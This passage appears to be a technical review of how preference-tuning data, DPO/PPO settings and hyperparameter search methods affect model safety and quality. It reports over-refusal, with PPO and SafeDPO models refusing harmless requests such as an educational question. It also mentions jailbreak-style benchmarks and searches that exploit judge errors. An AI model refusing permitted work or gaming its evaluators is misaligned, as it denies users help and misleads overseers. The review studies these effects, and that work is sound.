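The safety category combines two scores: the share of ToxiGen outputs that aren't toxic and the F1 score for refusals on XSTest. The SFT checkpoint scored 91.8 on the category and 85.3 on XSTest. If the category score is a plain average, under 2% of the checkpoint's ToxiGen outputs were toxic, so nearly all the room for improvement was on XSTest.

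Seven of the 14 datasets raised the safety score by at most 1.3 points, while the other seven lowered it by up to 33.7 points. The two large losses came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from different models.

Without the safety category, Chatbot Arena 2023 would have the fourth-highest average of the 14 instead of the second-lowest, and even the 2024 data would be slightly ahead of the SFT checkpoint. These datasets raised instruction following by more than six points, which is what many developers want from preference tuning, but they also did serious damage to safety.

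Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may also dislike refusals and reward whichever model complies. The combined score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The 2024 score would mean that 69% of ToxiGen outputs were toxic if XSTest had stayed at 85.3, or that the XSTest F1 score had fallen to about 18 if toxicity had stayed the same.

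On the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, DPO's safety score was 67.3 and PPO's was 79.4, so PPO's score fell about half as much as DPO's. On the other four datasets in that comparison, the two methods were within 0.7 points of each other, and DPO was ahead on three. PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points therefore comes entirely from Chatbot Arena.

It isn't clear why PPO did better there. DPO ran for three passes with a β of 0.01, while PPO ran for one pass with a KL penalty on the answers it generated, so the DPO model may have moved further from the reference model. Running DPO on the same data with a higher β, or for a single pass, would test this, but the comparison doesn't include such a run.

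A smaller loss of safety can also go unnoticed in a search that maximises the average. In the UltraFeedback experiments, using prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, gave an average of 57.9, which is 1.1 points above the SFT checkpoint, but safety fell by 4.3 points.

### Pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers

Xu and colleagues studied which preference pairs make a model safer. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. If both answers were safe, they marked the more helpful one as preferred; otherwise, they marked the safer one.

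They then removed the pairs with two unsafe answers, and after that the pairs with two safe answers. The safety rate is the share of answers that a separate evaluation model classifies as safe. Helpfulness is a score from another model, measured relative to Beaver, a publicly released model.

| Training pairs | DPO safety rate | DPO helpfulness | PPO safety rate | PPO helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
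| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Without two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Only one safe and one unsafe answer | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

Results are better compared within each column than across columns, because PPO and DPO may not have started from the same checkpoint. The first PPO result matches a run from an earlier SFT checkpoint than the first DPO result.

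Removing pairs with two unsafe answers improved both helpfulness and safety for DPO. This makes sense because training on such a pair favors one unsafe answer over another, which may make the preferred one more likely overall. For PPO, helpfulness rose but safety fell by 6.9 points. The removed pairs all had safety-based labels, so the remaining data put more weight on helpfulness, which would carry over to PPO through the reward model.

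After the pairs with two safe answers were also removed, the data had no examples in which a helpful answer was preferred over a safe but unhelpful one. Refusing is always safe, and Xu and colleagues found that the PPO model often refused to answer. The DPO model also became less helpful, but by a smaller amount.

The choice of how to filter the data affects the paper's main comparison of the two methods on SafeRLHF. DPO's safety rate of 95.8% and helpfulness of −2.86 in that comparison come from the most heavily filtered data. If only the pairs in which both responses were unsafe had been removed, DPO would have looked far more helpful and far less safe.

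SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, relies on a similar idea. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. It also adds a margin that applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *Suan* (2026) reports catastrophic over-refusal from both DPO and SafeDPO. In one example, models trained with each method refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes. The last row of the table shows much the same problem, but *Suan* proposes a competing method, so its comparison may be biased toward finding over-refusal.

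### Who writes the answers

Developers often build preference pairs cheaply by taking a strong model's answer as the preferred one and their own model's answer as the rejected one. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this works badly for safety. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, varying only the source of the pairs, and measured how often each model fulfilled harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. The figures here are averages over the six models.

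| Preferred and rejected answers | Harmful by GPT-4o's rating | No refusal phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | 57% | 86% |
| Larger model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Best and worst from six similar models | 28% | 63% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 22% | 36% |
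| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 54% |

In the first three rows, the preferred answer always comes from a different source than the rejected one, so a model can satisfy the loss by learning to recognise the source. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. By then the weight on nearly every pair had shrunk, and the model had probably learned more about GPT-4o's style than about harm. Wang and colleagues tried matching the answers' length and relevance and cleaning up their format, but none of these fixed the problem.

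The last four rows of the table show far better results than the first three. In those four, a person or a reward model had compared the answers on their merits. Whether the answers were compared this way seems to matter more than who wrote them. The paper draws a slightly different conclusion, that models learn safety best from their own answers.

The advantage of the model's own answers also depends on the measure. They beat the eleven-model pool by 8 points on GPT-4o's rating. But the pool was ahead by an average of 18 points on the keyword test, which counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, and it was not behind on any of the six models. GPT-4o's rating is probably the better measure, since an answer can be harmless without containing a refusal phrase. However, it counts an answer as a failure only if it gets the most harmful of five grades, and each model answered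 only 100 requests.

Each model's average score on five general tests varied by at most 0.02 between sources, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on single tests varied more; one Mistral model's truthfulness score, for example, ranged from 0.38 to 0.50. But all these scores come from separate runs on UltraFeedback prompts, so they don't show that the unsafe models were otherwise just as capable.

Using a model's own answers does not guarantee success. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from fulfilling harmful requests. One attempt paired refusals with harmful answers that the model itself had given. The training metrics were almost perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The test was small, but its result puts the true refusal rate below about 17% with 95% confidence.

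The explanation is that DPO's training metrics compare the probabilities of two complete answers. If a model would refuse a request one time in a million, making the refusal 22,000 times as likely raises the refusal rate to only about 2%. The metrics look excellent, but users see almost no change. An automated search that used the training loss or margin as its score would therefore be useless for safety, and might even select the worst data.

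DPO works better when the SFT checkpoint already writes answers like those in the preference data. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on SafeRLHF's safe answers before running DPO, the safety rate rose from 55.4% to 71.8%. They also repeated DPO on newly generated answers, a method that had narrowed PPO's lead on dialogue. This brought the safety rate to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, but helpfulness stayed around −3. PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% from the original checkpoint and 99.6% after the extra fine-tuning.

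The order of the preference pairs can also matter. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained with DPO in stages instead of mixing all the pairs. Across three model families and three seeds, their best schedule lowered the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points, with almost no over-refusal. It also matched the baseline's safety with three quarters of the data. Someone tuning only the learning rate and β would miss this improvement.

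### Whether optimisation settings alone change safety

The main sweeps of DPO and PPO settings provide little evidence about safety because none reports it separately. Xu and colleagues report a general reward for each β on dialogue, but no safety rate. Ivison and colleagues include safety in their overall average for each β but don't give it separately. Mahadik and colleagues score their DPO grid on chat quality and ability.

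*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tests a modified DPO on safety and usefulness at five learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. It reports that both the modified method and ordinary DPO are highly sensitive to the learning rate, and that 1 × 10⁻⁶ works best overall. *Suan* (2026) tunes its method on helpfulness, harmful requests and XSTest together, and chooses a β of 0.1. Sweeps of preference tuning that report both harmful compliance and over-refusal at each learning rate or β seem to be uncommon, so developers who want to set β with safety in mind have little evidence to guide them.

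The clearest numbers come from supervised fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) took chat models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on harmless instruction data, which often weakens a model's refusals. They varied the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation (the number of batches combined into one update) and number of passes through the data.

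| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled: standard | Tuned settings | Score on harmless prompts: standard | Tuned settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3 3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

So optimisation settings alone can change safety a great deal. Smaller learning rates and larger batches helped, apparently because they kept the parameters closer to those of the original model. Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the parameters. As the noise increased, the model's general usefulness declined slowly, but its refusals disappeared at a certain level.

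Preference tuning on helpfulness data resembles supervised fine-tuning when both start from a fairly safe model and train it on something other than safety. But DPO and PPO have a β that keeps the model near its starting point, and supervised fine-tuning normally doesn't. The same settings may therefore matter less in preference tuning, or matter only when β is low.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the dataset had an even larger effect than tuning the settings. With standard settings, Llama 2 fulfilled 16.0% of harmful requests after training on a dataset called Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca. After training on 15,000 examples from a third dataset, ORCA, it fulfilled none, and it scored higher on general usefulness than with Dolly.

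They also tested a method that keeps a running average of the parameters during training, and it did better than tuning the ordinary settings. With Llama 2, it lowered harmful compliance on the same test to 2.5% and kept the score on harmless prompts at 80.0. Tuning the ordinary settings had lowered that score by 5.7 points, so at least part of that drop wasn't necessary for safety.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that safety results also depend on when in training they are measured. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets with four adapter settings each, and checked safety after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they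 had been at the start. If preference tuning behaves the same way, a search that drops weak runs early would measure safety when it is at its worst.

Some of the apparent harm in that experiment wasn't real. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter began to answer safety prompts the same way, and the judge model marked many of these answers as unsafe. Two judges also disagreed about the effects of fine-tuning even when the answers were coherent. An automated search can exploit a judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's, so it needs either a second judge or a person who reads some of the answers.

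### Harmful compliance against over-refusal

A single safety score often can't tell better recognition of harmful requests from a habit of refusing more of everything. Let c be the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that a model fulfils, and o the share of safe prompts that it refuses. With 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the F1 score is

F1 = (1 − c) / (1 − c/2 + 0.625 · o)

The SFT checkpoint's score of 0.853 could describe either of two models that most people would consider very different: one that refuses every unsafe prompt and 28% of the safe ones, or one that never refuses a safe prompt but fulfils 26% of the unsafe ones.

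*DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects preference pairs for safety training, separately measures refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, counting a partial refusal as half. This check takes little work and should be standard. Neither *More is Less* nor Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF comparison reports a refusal rate on safe prompts, so their safest models may be safe partly because they are too cautious.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1% of requests to Kim and colleagues' tuned Llama 2 were harmful, the better settings would prevent about 11 harmful answers per 10,000 requests and spoil about 570 good ones, or about 50 for each harmful answer prevented. In practice they would probably spoil fewer, because the harmless prompts in that test were unusually complex. The tradeoff might still be worthwhile if the harmful answers were instructions for making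 a weapon, but it clearly wouldn't be if they were only mildly rude.

A search over configurations needs a rule for trading helpfulness against safety. If it uses a weighted average of the two, a large enough gain in one can offset any loss in the other. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues for limiting how often fine-tuning makes safety worse and improving performance within that limit. The same rule would suit the search, which could discard every candidate above the limit and pick the most helpful of the rest.

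Enforcing a strict limit on the failure rate takes many test prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of harmful requests takes 299 prompts without a failure. A search makes the problem worse because it tests many configurations. If 100 configurations each have a true failure rate of 2%, about 13 will pass a 100-prompt test without a failure by luck, and the search would then choose among them as if they were safe. With 299 prompts, probably none would pass.

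### When the starting model is already safe

Ivison and colleagues' SFT checkpoint started at 91.8, so no dataset could have added more than 8.2 points. Of the 14 datasets, the best raised the score by 1.3 points and the worst lowered it by 33.7. Their model based on Llama 3 started at 92.8, and all four tuned versions scored slightly lower, between 91.0 and 91.8. Differences of a point or so could be noise, but there is little sign that ordinary preference tuning improved safety in either model.

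In such cases, search mostly helps by preventing harm. Its value depends on how often people would otherwise make a bad choice and fail to notice. If one project in twenty picked data that lowered its safety score by 30 points, avoiding that mistake would raise the average score across projects by 1.5 points. Most of this benefit doesn't require a search, though. A safety test of the finished model would have exposed the Chatbot Arena problem, and the developers could have switched to another dataset.

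The choice of method and data can make a large difference when a model starts out unsafe. Xu and colleagues' first SFT checkpoint had a safety rate of 41.6%, which PPO raised to 99.5% and DPO to only 55.4%. A team that had settled for the DPO result could have gained more than 40 points from a wider search.

Whether a model already counts as safe also depends on the test. After tuning, Kim and colleagues' Llama 2 fulfilled fewer than 5% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. On WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, the same model gave harmful answers 49% of the time. Parameter averaging reduced this to 37%. An automated search that used AdvBench to score this model would have almost no room to improve the score.

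## Search over a fixed set of hyperparameters

A search program needs a score to maximise, a rule for choosing the next configuration and a rule for how long to train it. Mahadik and colleagues compared five common methods on their DPO results: random search, TPE, CQR, ASHA and BOHB. Each searched over the learning rate and β, with the data, the loss and all other settings fixed.

### How the methods choose the next trial

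Random search ignores the results of earlier trials and trains every configuration to the end.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) also trains every configuration to the end, but it uses the finished trials to choose the next one. It divides them into a better group and a worse group and estimates how densely each group covers every part of the search space. If ℓ(c) is the density of the better group at configuration c, and g(c) is the density of the worse group, TPE looks for a configuration with a high value of

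ℓ(c) / g(c)

Mahadik and colleagues put the best third of trials in the better group. If those trials had learning rates near 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the others mostly had higher ones, the next trial would probably use a rate near 4 × 10⁻⁷ too.

Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) predicts a range of scores for each configuration. To predict quantile α, it fits a model that minimises this loss over finished trials, where y is the actual score and ŷ the prediction:

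loss = α(y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − α)(ŷ − y) otherwise

With α at 0.9, a prediction that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore a score that 90% of such trials would fall below. A model fitted to a handful of trials can easily be overconfident, so CQR adjusts its ranges to fit how often real scores fall inside them. In *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023), the program chooses a trial by drawing one random quantile for each candidate and picking the candidate with the highest value. Candidates with uncertain scores sometimes draw a high value, so the program keeps exploring.

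ASHA and BOHB save compute by stopping weak runs early. Both build on successive halving, which *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) illustrates with nine configurations. All nine train for a ninth of a full run, the best three continue to a third, and the best one continues to the end. If each run resumes where it stopped, the total is about 2.3 full runs instead of 9.

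In the plain version, every run in a round has to finish before any can continue, so one slow run leaves processors idle. ASHA, the asynchronous version, continues a run as soon as it ranks high enough among those that have reached the same point. If no run qualifies, it starts a new random configuration. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this keeps all the processors busy. However, ASHA also continues some runs that it shouldn't, roughly √n of them in a first round of n, according to Li and colleagues. That is 1% of the runs when n is 10,000, but 25% when n is 16.

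BOHB stops runs early in a similar way, but it uses a statistical model of earlier results to propose new configurations instead of drawing them at random.

Li and colleagues describe order-of-magnitude speedups from successive halving on other machine learning tasks. But if every candidate has to train for at least a share p of a full run, early stopping can't reduce training by more than a factor of 1/p. In the DPO simulations, the first cut came at step 400 of 2,031, so the limit was a factor of about 5. The schedule kept half the remaining runs at each of steps 400, 800 and 1,600. Sixteen candidates would then need the equivalent of 6.7 full runs instead of 16, which reduces training by a factor of 2.4.

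### Which score to search on

The easiest score to compute for DPO is the validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training, which requires no generated answers and no judge. Mahadik and colleagues calculated it on 1,300 pairs and measured the regret of the configuration with the lowest loss. Averaged over the five Qwen3 sizes, the regret was 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. Picking a configuration at random would give an expected regret of 0.50 if scores were spread evenly between worst and best, so validation loss was about as useful as guessing. At 0.6 billion parameters, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

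One problem is that β is part of the loss. A pair with an h of 50 has a loss of 0.47 when β is 0.01 and 0.13 when β is 0.04, even if the two models are identical. Comparing only configurations with the same β removes this problem but doesn't make the loss reliable. The rank correlation between validation loss and the overall score then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here a positive value means that a lower loss went with a better score.)

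Reward accuracy avoids the problem with β because it counts only how often the model has shifted probability towards the preferred answer. On the training pairs, it ranked configurations almost perfectly at the two smallest sizes, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters the correlations were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11.

Reward accuracy can also be too close to its maximum to help choose between configurations. Bolliger and Jäger (2026) used it in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* to tune a variant of DPO that teaches a model to follow trusted instructions over less trusted ones. All six configurations scored at least 0.986 on held-out pairs, and the top three were within 0.005 of one another. The selected configuration used the highest value tested for one hyperparameter, so the sweep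 didn't establish where the optimum was.

Mahadik and colleagues also ran an actual search on validation loss, using TPE with 20 trials per model size. The selected configurations had a mean regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. At 4 and 14 billion parameters, they were the best of all trials on static benchmarks. At 1.7 billion, the selected model ranked 16th of 18 on chat. The search started from different SFT checkpoints and covered a different range, so its regrets aren't directly comparable with those above. Still, validation loss again predicted chat quality less well than static abilities.

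Anyone searching on the benchmarks themselves has to choose which ones to use. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks in each group, and the correlation between the chat rankings from two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B.

| Parameters | Chat benchmarks with one another | Static benchmarks with one another | Qwen judge with Gemma judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
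| 0.6 billion | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

The static benchmarks test unrelated abilities, so their disagreement is not surprising, but it makes their average depend heavily on which ones it includes. The chat benchmarks all measure roughly the same thing, so a search on their average is less sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

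From 1.7 billion parameters up, the two judges ranked the configurations almost identically. The Qwen judge's agreement with the Gemma judge makes it less likely that it scored some Qwen models higher for their style. Both judges could still share a bias, for example towards long answers. They agreed less on single benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.45 on MT-Bench at 14 billion parameters, so averaging several benchmarks helps.

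At 0.6 billion parameters, the judges disagreed, possibly because the answers were too similar in quality to rank. With only nine configurations, a correlation needs a magnitude of around 0.7 to be statistically significant, so −0.27 is consistent with no relation. Whether the relation is negative or absent, a very small model is a poor substitute for a large one when choosing chat settings.

An average can also hide a benchmark that correlates poorly with the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chat benchmarks had a mean correlation of only 0.32, but it was 0.92 without AlpacaEval.

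### Settings from another model or dataset

The approach that takes the least compute is to skip the search and reuse settings from a similar model. Mahadik and colleagues tested this on the nine configurations that every model size shared. The best settings for 0.6 billion parameters were also the best for 1.7 billion. The same settings had a regret of 0.997 at 4 billion parameters, nearly the worst possible, but only 0.287 at 8 billion. The difference in size between two models therefore did not predict whether settings would transfer.

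The chat rankings fell into two groups by model size. The rankings for the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.70, and those for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion had correlations of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. Every correlation between the groups was negative, so someone who tuned on a 1.7-billion-parameter model to save compute would tend to choose settings that were bad for a model of 4 billion parameters or more.

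Rankings transferred no more reliably between model families. The correlation was 0.67 between Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, but −0.67 between Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and −0.40 between the two 8-billion-parameter models.

Settings also transferred badly between preference datasets. The next table compares Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the main dataset in these experiments, with UltraFeedback. Each figure is the regret on all eleven benchmarks from using one dataset's best settings on the other.

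| Parameters | From Dolci to UltraFeedback | From UltraFeedback to Dolci |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on either dataset was the worst on the other. Choosing one of the nine at random would have been better, on average, than reusing the best setting from the other dataset.

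The length of training may explain part of this. The best learning rate for these two models was 1 × 10⁻⁶ on Dolci, over about 2,031 steps, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ on UltraFeedback, over about 469 steps. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives nearly the same result for both, 0.0020 and 0.0019. The weights may have had to change by a similar total amount on both datasets, in which case the number of pairs matters more than their content. Running four passes over UltraFeedback at the lower learning rate would test this. Training length doesn't obviously explain why the best β rose too. The best learning rate on UltraFeedback was also at the edge of the grid, so a value outside the grid might have worked better.

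In practice, a team that changes its preference data should expect to tune again instead of keeping its old settings.

### Choosing from partial runs

A short run on the target model was a better guide than a full search on a different model. At step 600, about 30% of the way through training, the ranking of configurations on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration ranked first at step 600 also finished first.

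Results for Llama were similar. The hyperparameter setting that led at step 400 also finished first for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models, but had a regret of 0.145 for the 1-billion-parameter model. On UltraFeedback, chat rankings 30% of the way through training had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final rankings.

Rankings taken earlier than that can be misleading. On UltraFeedback at 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.08 at 20% of training and 0.72 at 30%. On Dolci, the chat rankings at step 200 poorly predicted the final rankings for the two largest models. The learning rate in these runs rises for the first tenth of training and then declines, so at step 200 it has just peaked and the configurations have had little time to diverge. A partial run should also follow the full run's learning-rate schedule, because a complete run of 600 steps would already have lowered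 the learning rate to zero and might produce a different ranking.

Suppose a team trains 16 candidates to 30% and finishes only the best one. The cost in full runs is

16 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 5.5

instead of 16, which is 2.9 times less training. Finishing the best three, as insurance against a misleading early ranking, costs 6.9 full runs and reduces the factor to 2.3.

This leaves out evaluation, and stopping a run early doesn't reduce the compute needed to evaluate its model. Mahadik and colleagues used 8,454 GPU-hours for training and 3,395 for evaluation, or about 40% as much for evaluation as for training. For most runs, that evaluation covered about eleven checkpoints, with two judges. If scoring a candidate once takes an eleventh of that 40%, the saving falls only from a factor of 2.9 to 2.7. If it takes the full 40%, the saving falls to a factor of 1.8.

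Evaluation takes up the largest share of the compute when models are small and runs are short. At 0.6 billion parameters, evaluation used 410 GPU-hours and training used 234, while at 14 billion, evaluation used 614 and training used 2,809.

The correlation at step 600 was lowest at 14 billion parameters, so partial runs may be least reliable for the models on which they would save the most compute. Early safety scores could also be misleading if harmful answers peak early in DPO, as they did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

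### Adaptive search against random search

Mahadik and colleagues simulated the five search methods to compare them without training thousands of models. They interpolated between their measured results to predict a chat score for any learning rate and β within the tested range, at every stage of training. They interpolated in four ways, using either a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface, or the average of the nearest one, three or five measured configurations. Each simulated search could train two models at a time for as long as eight consecutive full runs would take, which is enough for about 16 full runs. They repeated each search with 25 random seeds.

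The table gives the average score of the configuration that random search finally chose, and the improvement from each adaptive method. Scores are standardised, so 1 is the standard deviation between configurations on a benchmark.

| Interpolation | Random search | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process | 1.07 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Nearest configuration | 1.22 | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
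| Nearest three | 1.07 | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Nearest five | 0.95 | +0.09 | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

Only CQR was significantly better than random search with all four interpolations. With a smaller budget, equal to about two full runs, no method was detectably better than random search. CQR, for example, starts with five random trials, so it never used its model at this budget.

These gains are small. At 4 billion parameters, 16 configurations spanned 295 Elo points, which would make the standard deviation about 84 points if the ratings were normally distributed. CQR's gain at that size with the Gaussian process was 0.08 standard deviations, which would be roughly 7 Elo points, enough to win 51% of comparisons with the model that random search chose.

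The gains also varied with model size. With the Gaussian process, no adaptive method gained more than 0.02 at 1.7 billion parameters, while ASHA gained 0.29 and BOHB 0.24 at 14 billion. The search covered a fiftyfold range of learning rates for the largest model, compared with eightfold for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so random search could waste more trials. At 8 billion parameters, CQR gained 0.20 and ASHA gained nothing, so a team couldn't have known in advance which method to pick.

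Random search is hard to beat here because there are only two settings, the ranges already exclude most of the disastrous values, and 16 trials cover those ranges fairly well. A person who looks at the results after every few runs would probably also beat random search, but the simulation doesn't include that comparison. The gain over a person tuning by hand could therefore be smaller than these figures, or even negative.

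The simulated scores also include no new noise. A training run that scored well by luck in the original grid remains a high point on the surface, and a program gets full credit for finding it.

### Language-model agents in a fixed search space

A language model could in principle do better than these methods, because its training data describes thousands of other training runs and it can roughly estimate a sensible learning rate. In March 2026, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* on autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model to improve the model.

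The model had about 50 million parameters, and each trial trained it from scratch for five minutes. Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 settings from the code, including the model's depth, several learning rates and the batch size. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, with three seeds. The score is bits per byte, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Every search started from a configuration that scored about 0.991.

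| Method | What it can change | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5 27B | any code | 0.9814 | 12% |
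| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES are classical search methods. SMAC uses a collection of decision trees to predict the scores of configurations. CMA-ES samples configurations from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones.

Within the 14 settings, the classical methods clearly beat the agents. The Qwen agent barely improved on the starting configuration because it made tiny changes and stayed in one small region. Two other methods that used a language model explored widely, but about half of their trials ran out of memory. This was nearly as often as with random search, even though the two methods could see which earlier trials had failed.

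The result for agents that can edit any code is less clear. With Opus 4.6, the agent effectively tied with TPE, finishing 0.0002 behind when the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0027 for the agent and 0.0019 for TPE. The agent did much better with Opus 4.6 than with Qwen, and developers have since released stronger models, so a current agent might well beat TPE.

Centaur, the hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues designed, did best. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of trials a language model receives the centre and shape of the CMA-ES sampling distribution, along with recent results. The model can then replace the configuration CMA-ES proposed, and nearly always does. In one example, it rounded the batch sizes to powers of two and chose an attention pattern that needs less compute.

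The language model's knowledge may not explain the hybrid's success. In one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the language model chose 32% of the trials and found 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to succeed than those of CMA-ES. A language model with only 0.8 billion parameters reached a score of 0.9744 when it chose 10% of trials, almost as good as Opus 4.6 choosing 30%. When the 27-billion-parameter model chose 80% of trials, the score was 0.9902, hardly better than at the start. These variations had only two seeds each. The hybrid did clearly improve consistency, cutting the standard deviation between seeds from 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone to 0.0005 with Qwen 27B.

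Adaptive search had a much larger advantage over random search here than in the DPO simulations. Random search improved the starting score by about 0.004, while TPE improved it by about 0.014. The autoresearch task has 14 settings instead of two, more than half of random configurations crash, and five-minute trials allow about 300 attempts. A team tuning DPO on a 14-billion-parameter model, at 165 GPU-hours per run, can make perhaps a twentieth as many. However, the language model's inference time, which Ferreira and colleagues left out of the budget, would be negligible compared with a run of that length.

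### Changing the settings during training

All of these searches look for one configuration to use throughout training. LLMZero, an agent system built at Amazon, can change the settings partway through. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to GRPO on tasks whose answers a program can check. This is reinforcement learning without human preferences, but it has many of the same settings as PPO, including β.

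LLMZero builds a tree of training runs. A language model reads the curves from an earlier run, diagnoses what went wrong, and proposes new settings and a saved checkpoint to continue from. A path through the tree is therefore a training schedule with several stages. Every 15 minutes, a separate language model call compares the current run with the best so far and decides whether to stop the current one.

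Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on four tasks and compared LLMZero with three baselines. One reused a practitioner's settings from other tasks. Random search varied nine settings over eight runs. Grid search varied only the learning rate and the adapter rank, with eight runs on most tasks. The scores are percentages on the test questions.

| Task | Before training | Practitioner's settings | Random search | Grid search | LLMZero |
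| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 35.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.0 | 42.6 |
| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | about 77.5 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 58.5 |

LLMZero scored highest on all four tasks, beating the better of the two searches by 1.1 to 4.7 points. Each test had 500 questions, so sampling error alone is about ±3 to 4 points on each score, and the results come from single training runs. The lead on chemistry could easily be chance, but winning on all four tasks is stronger evidence than any single win.

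The practitioner's settings in this comparison were defaults inherited from tasks such as mathematics. They specified one pass over the data, while random search used three or five and grid search used five, so some of the improvement over the practitioner comes from longer training. Nobody tuned by hand for these four tasks, so the results don't measure a gain over hand-tuned settings.

The baselines also had a narrower search space. All four of LLMZero's best schedules ended with a β between 0.002 and 0.01. Random search could not set β above 0.001, and grid search kept it at 0.001. A random search with a wider range might have closed some of the gap.

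An experiment on the music task best indicates where the gains came from. When Fang and colleagues prevented LLMZero from building multi-stage schedules, its score fell from 82.2 to 72.8, slightly below random search. So the language model was apparently no better than random search at picking one fixed configuration. Its advantage came from being able to change the configuration during training, which enlarged the search space and raised f*.

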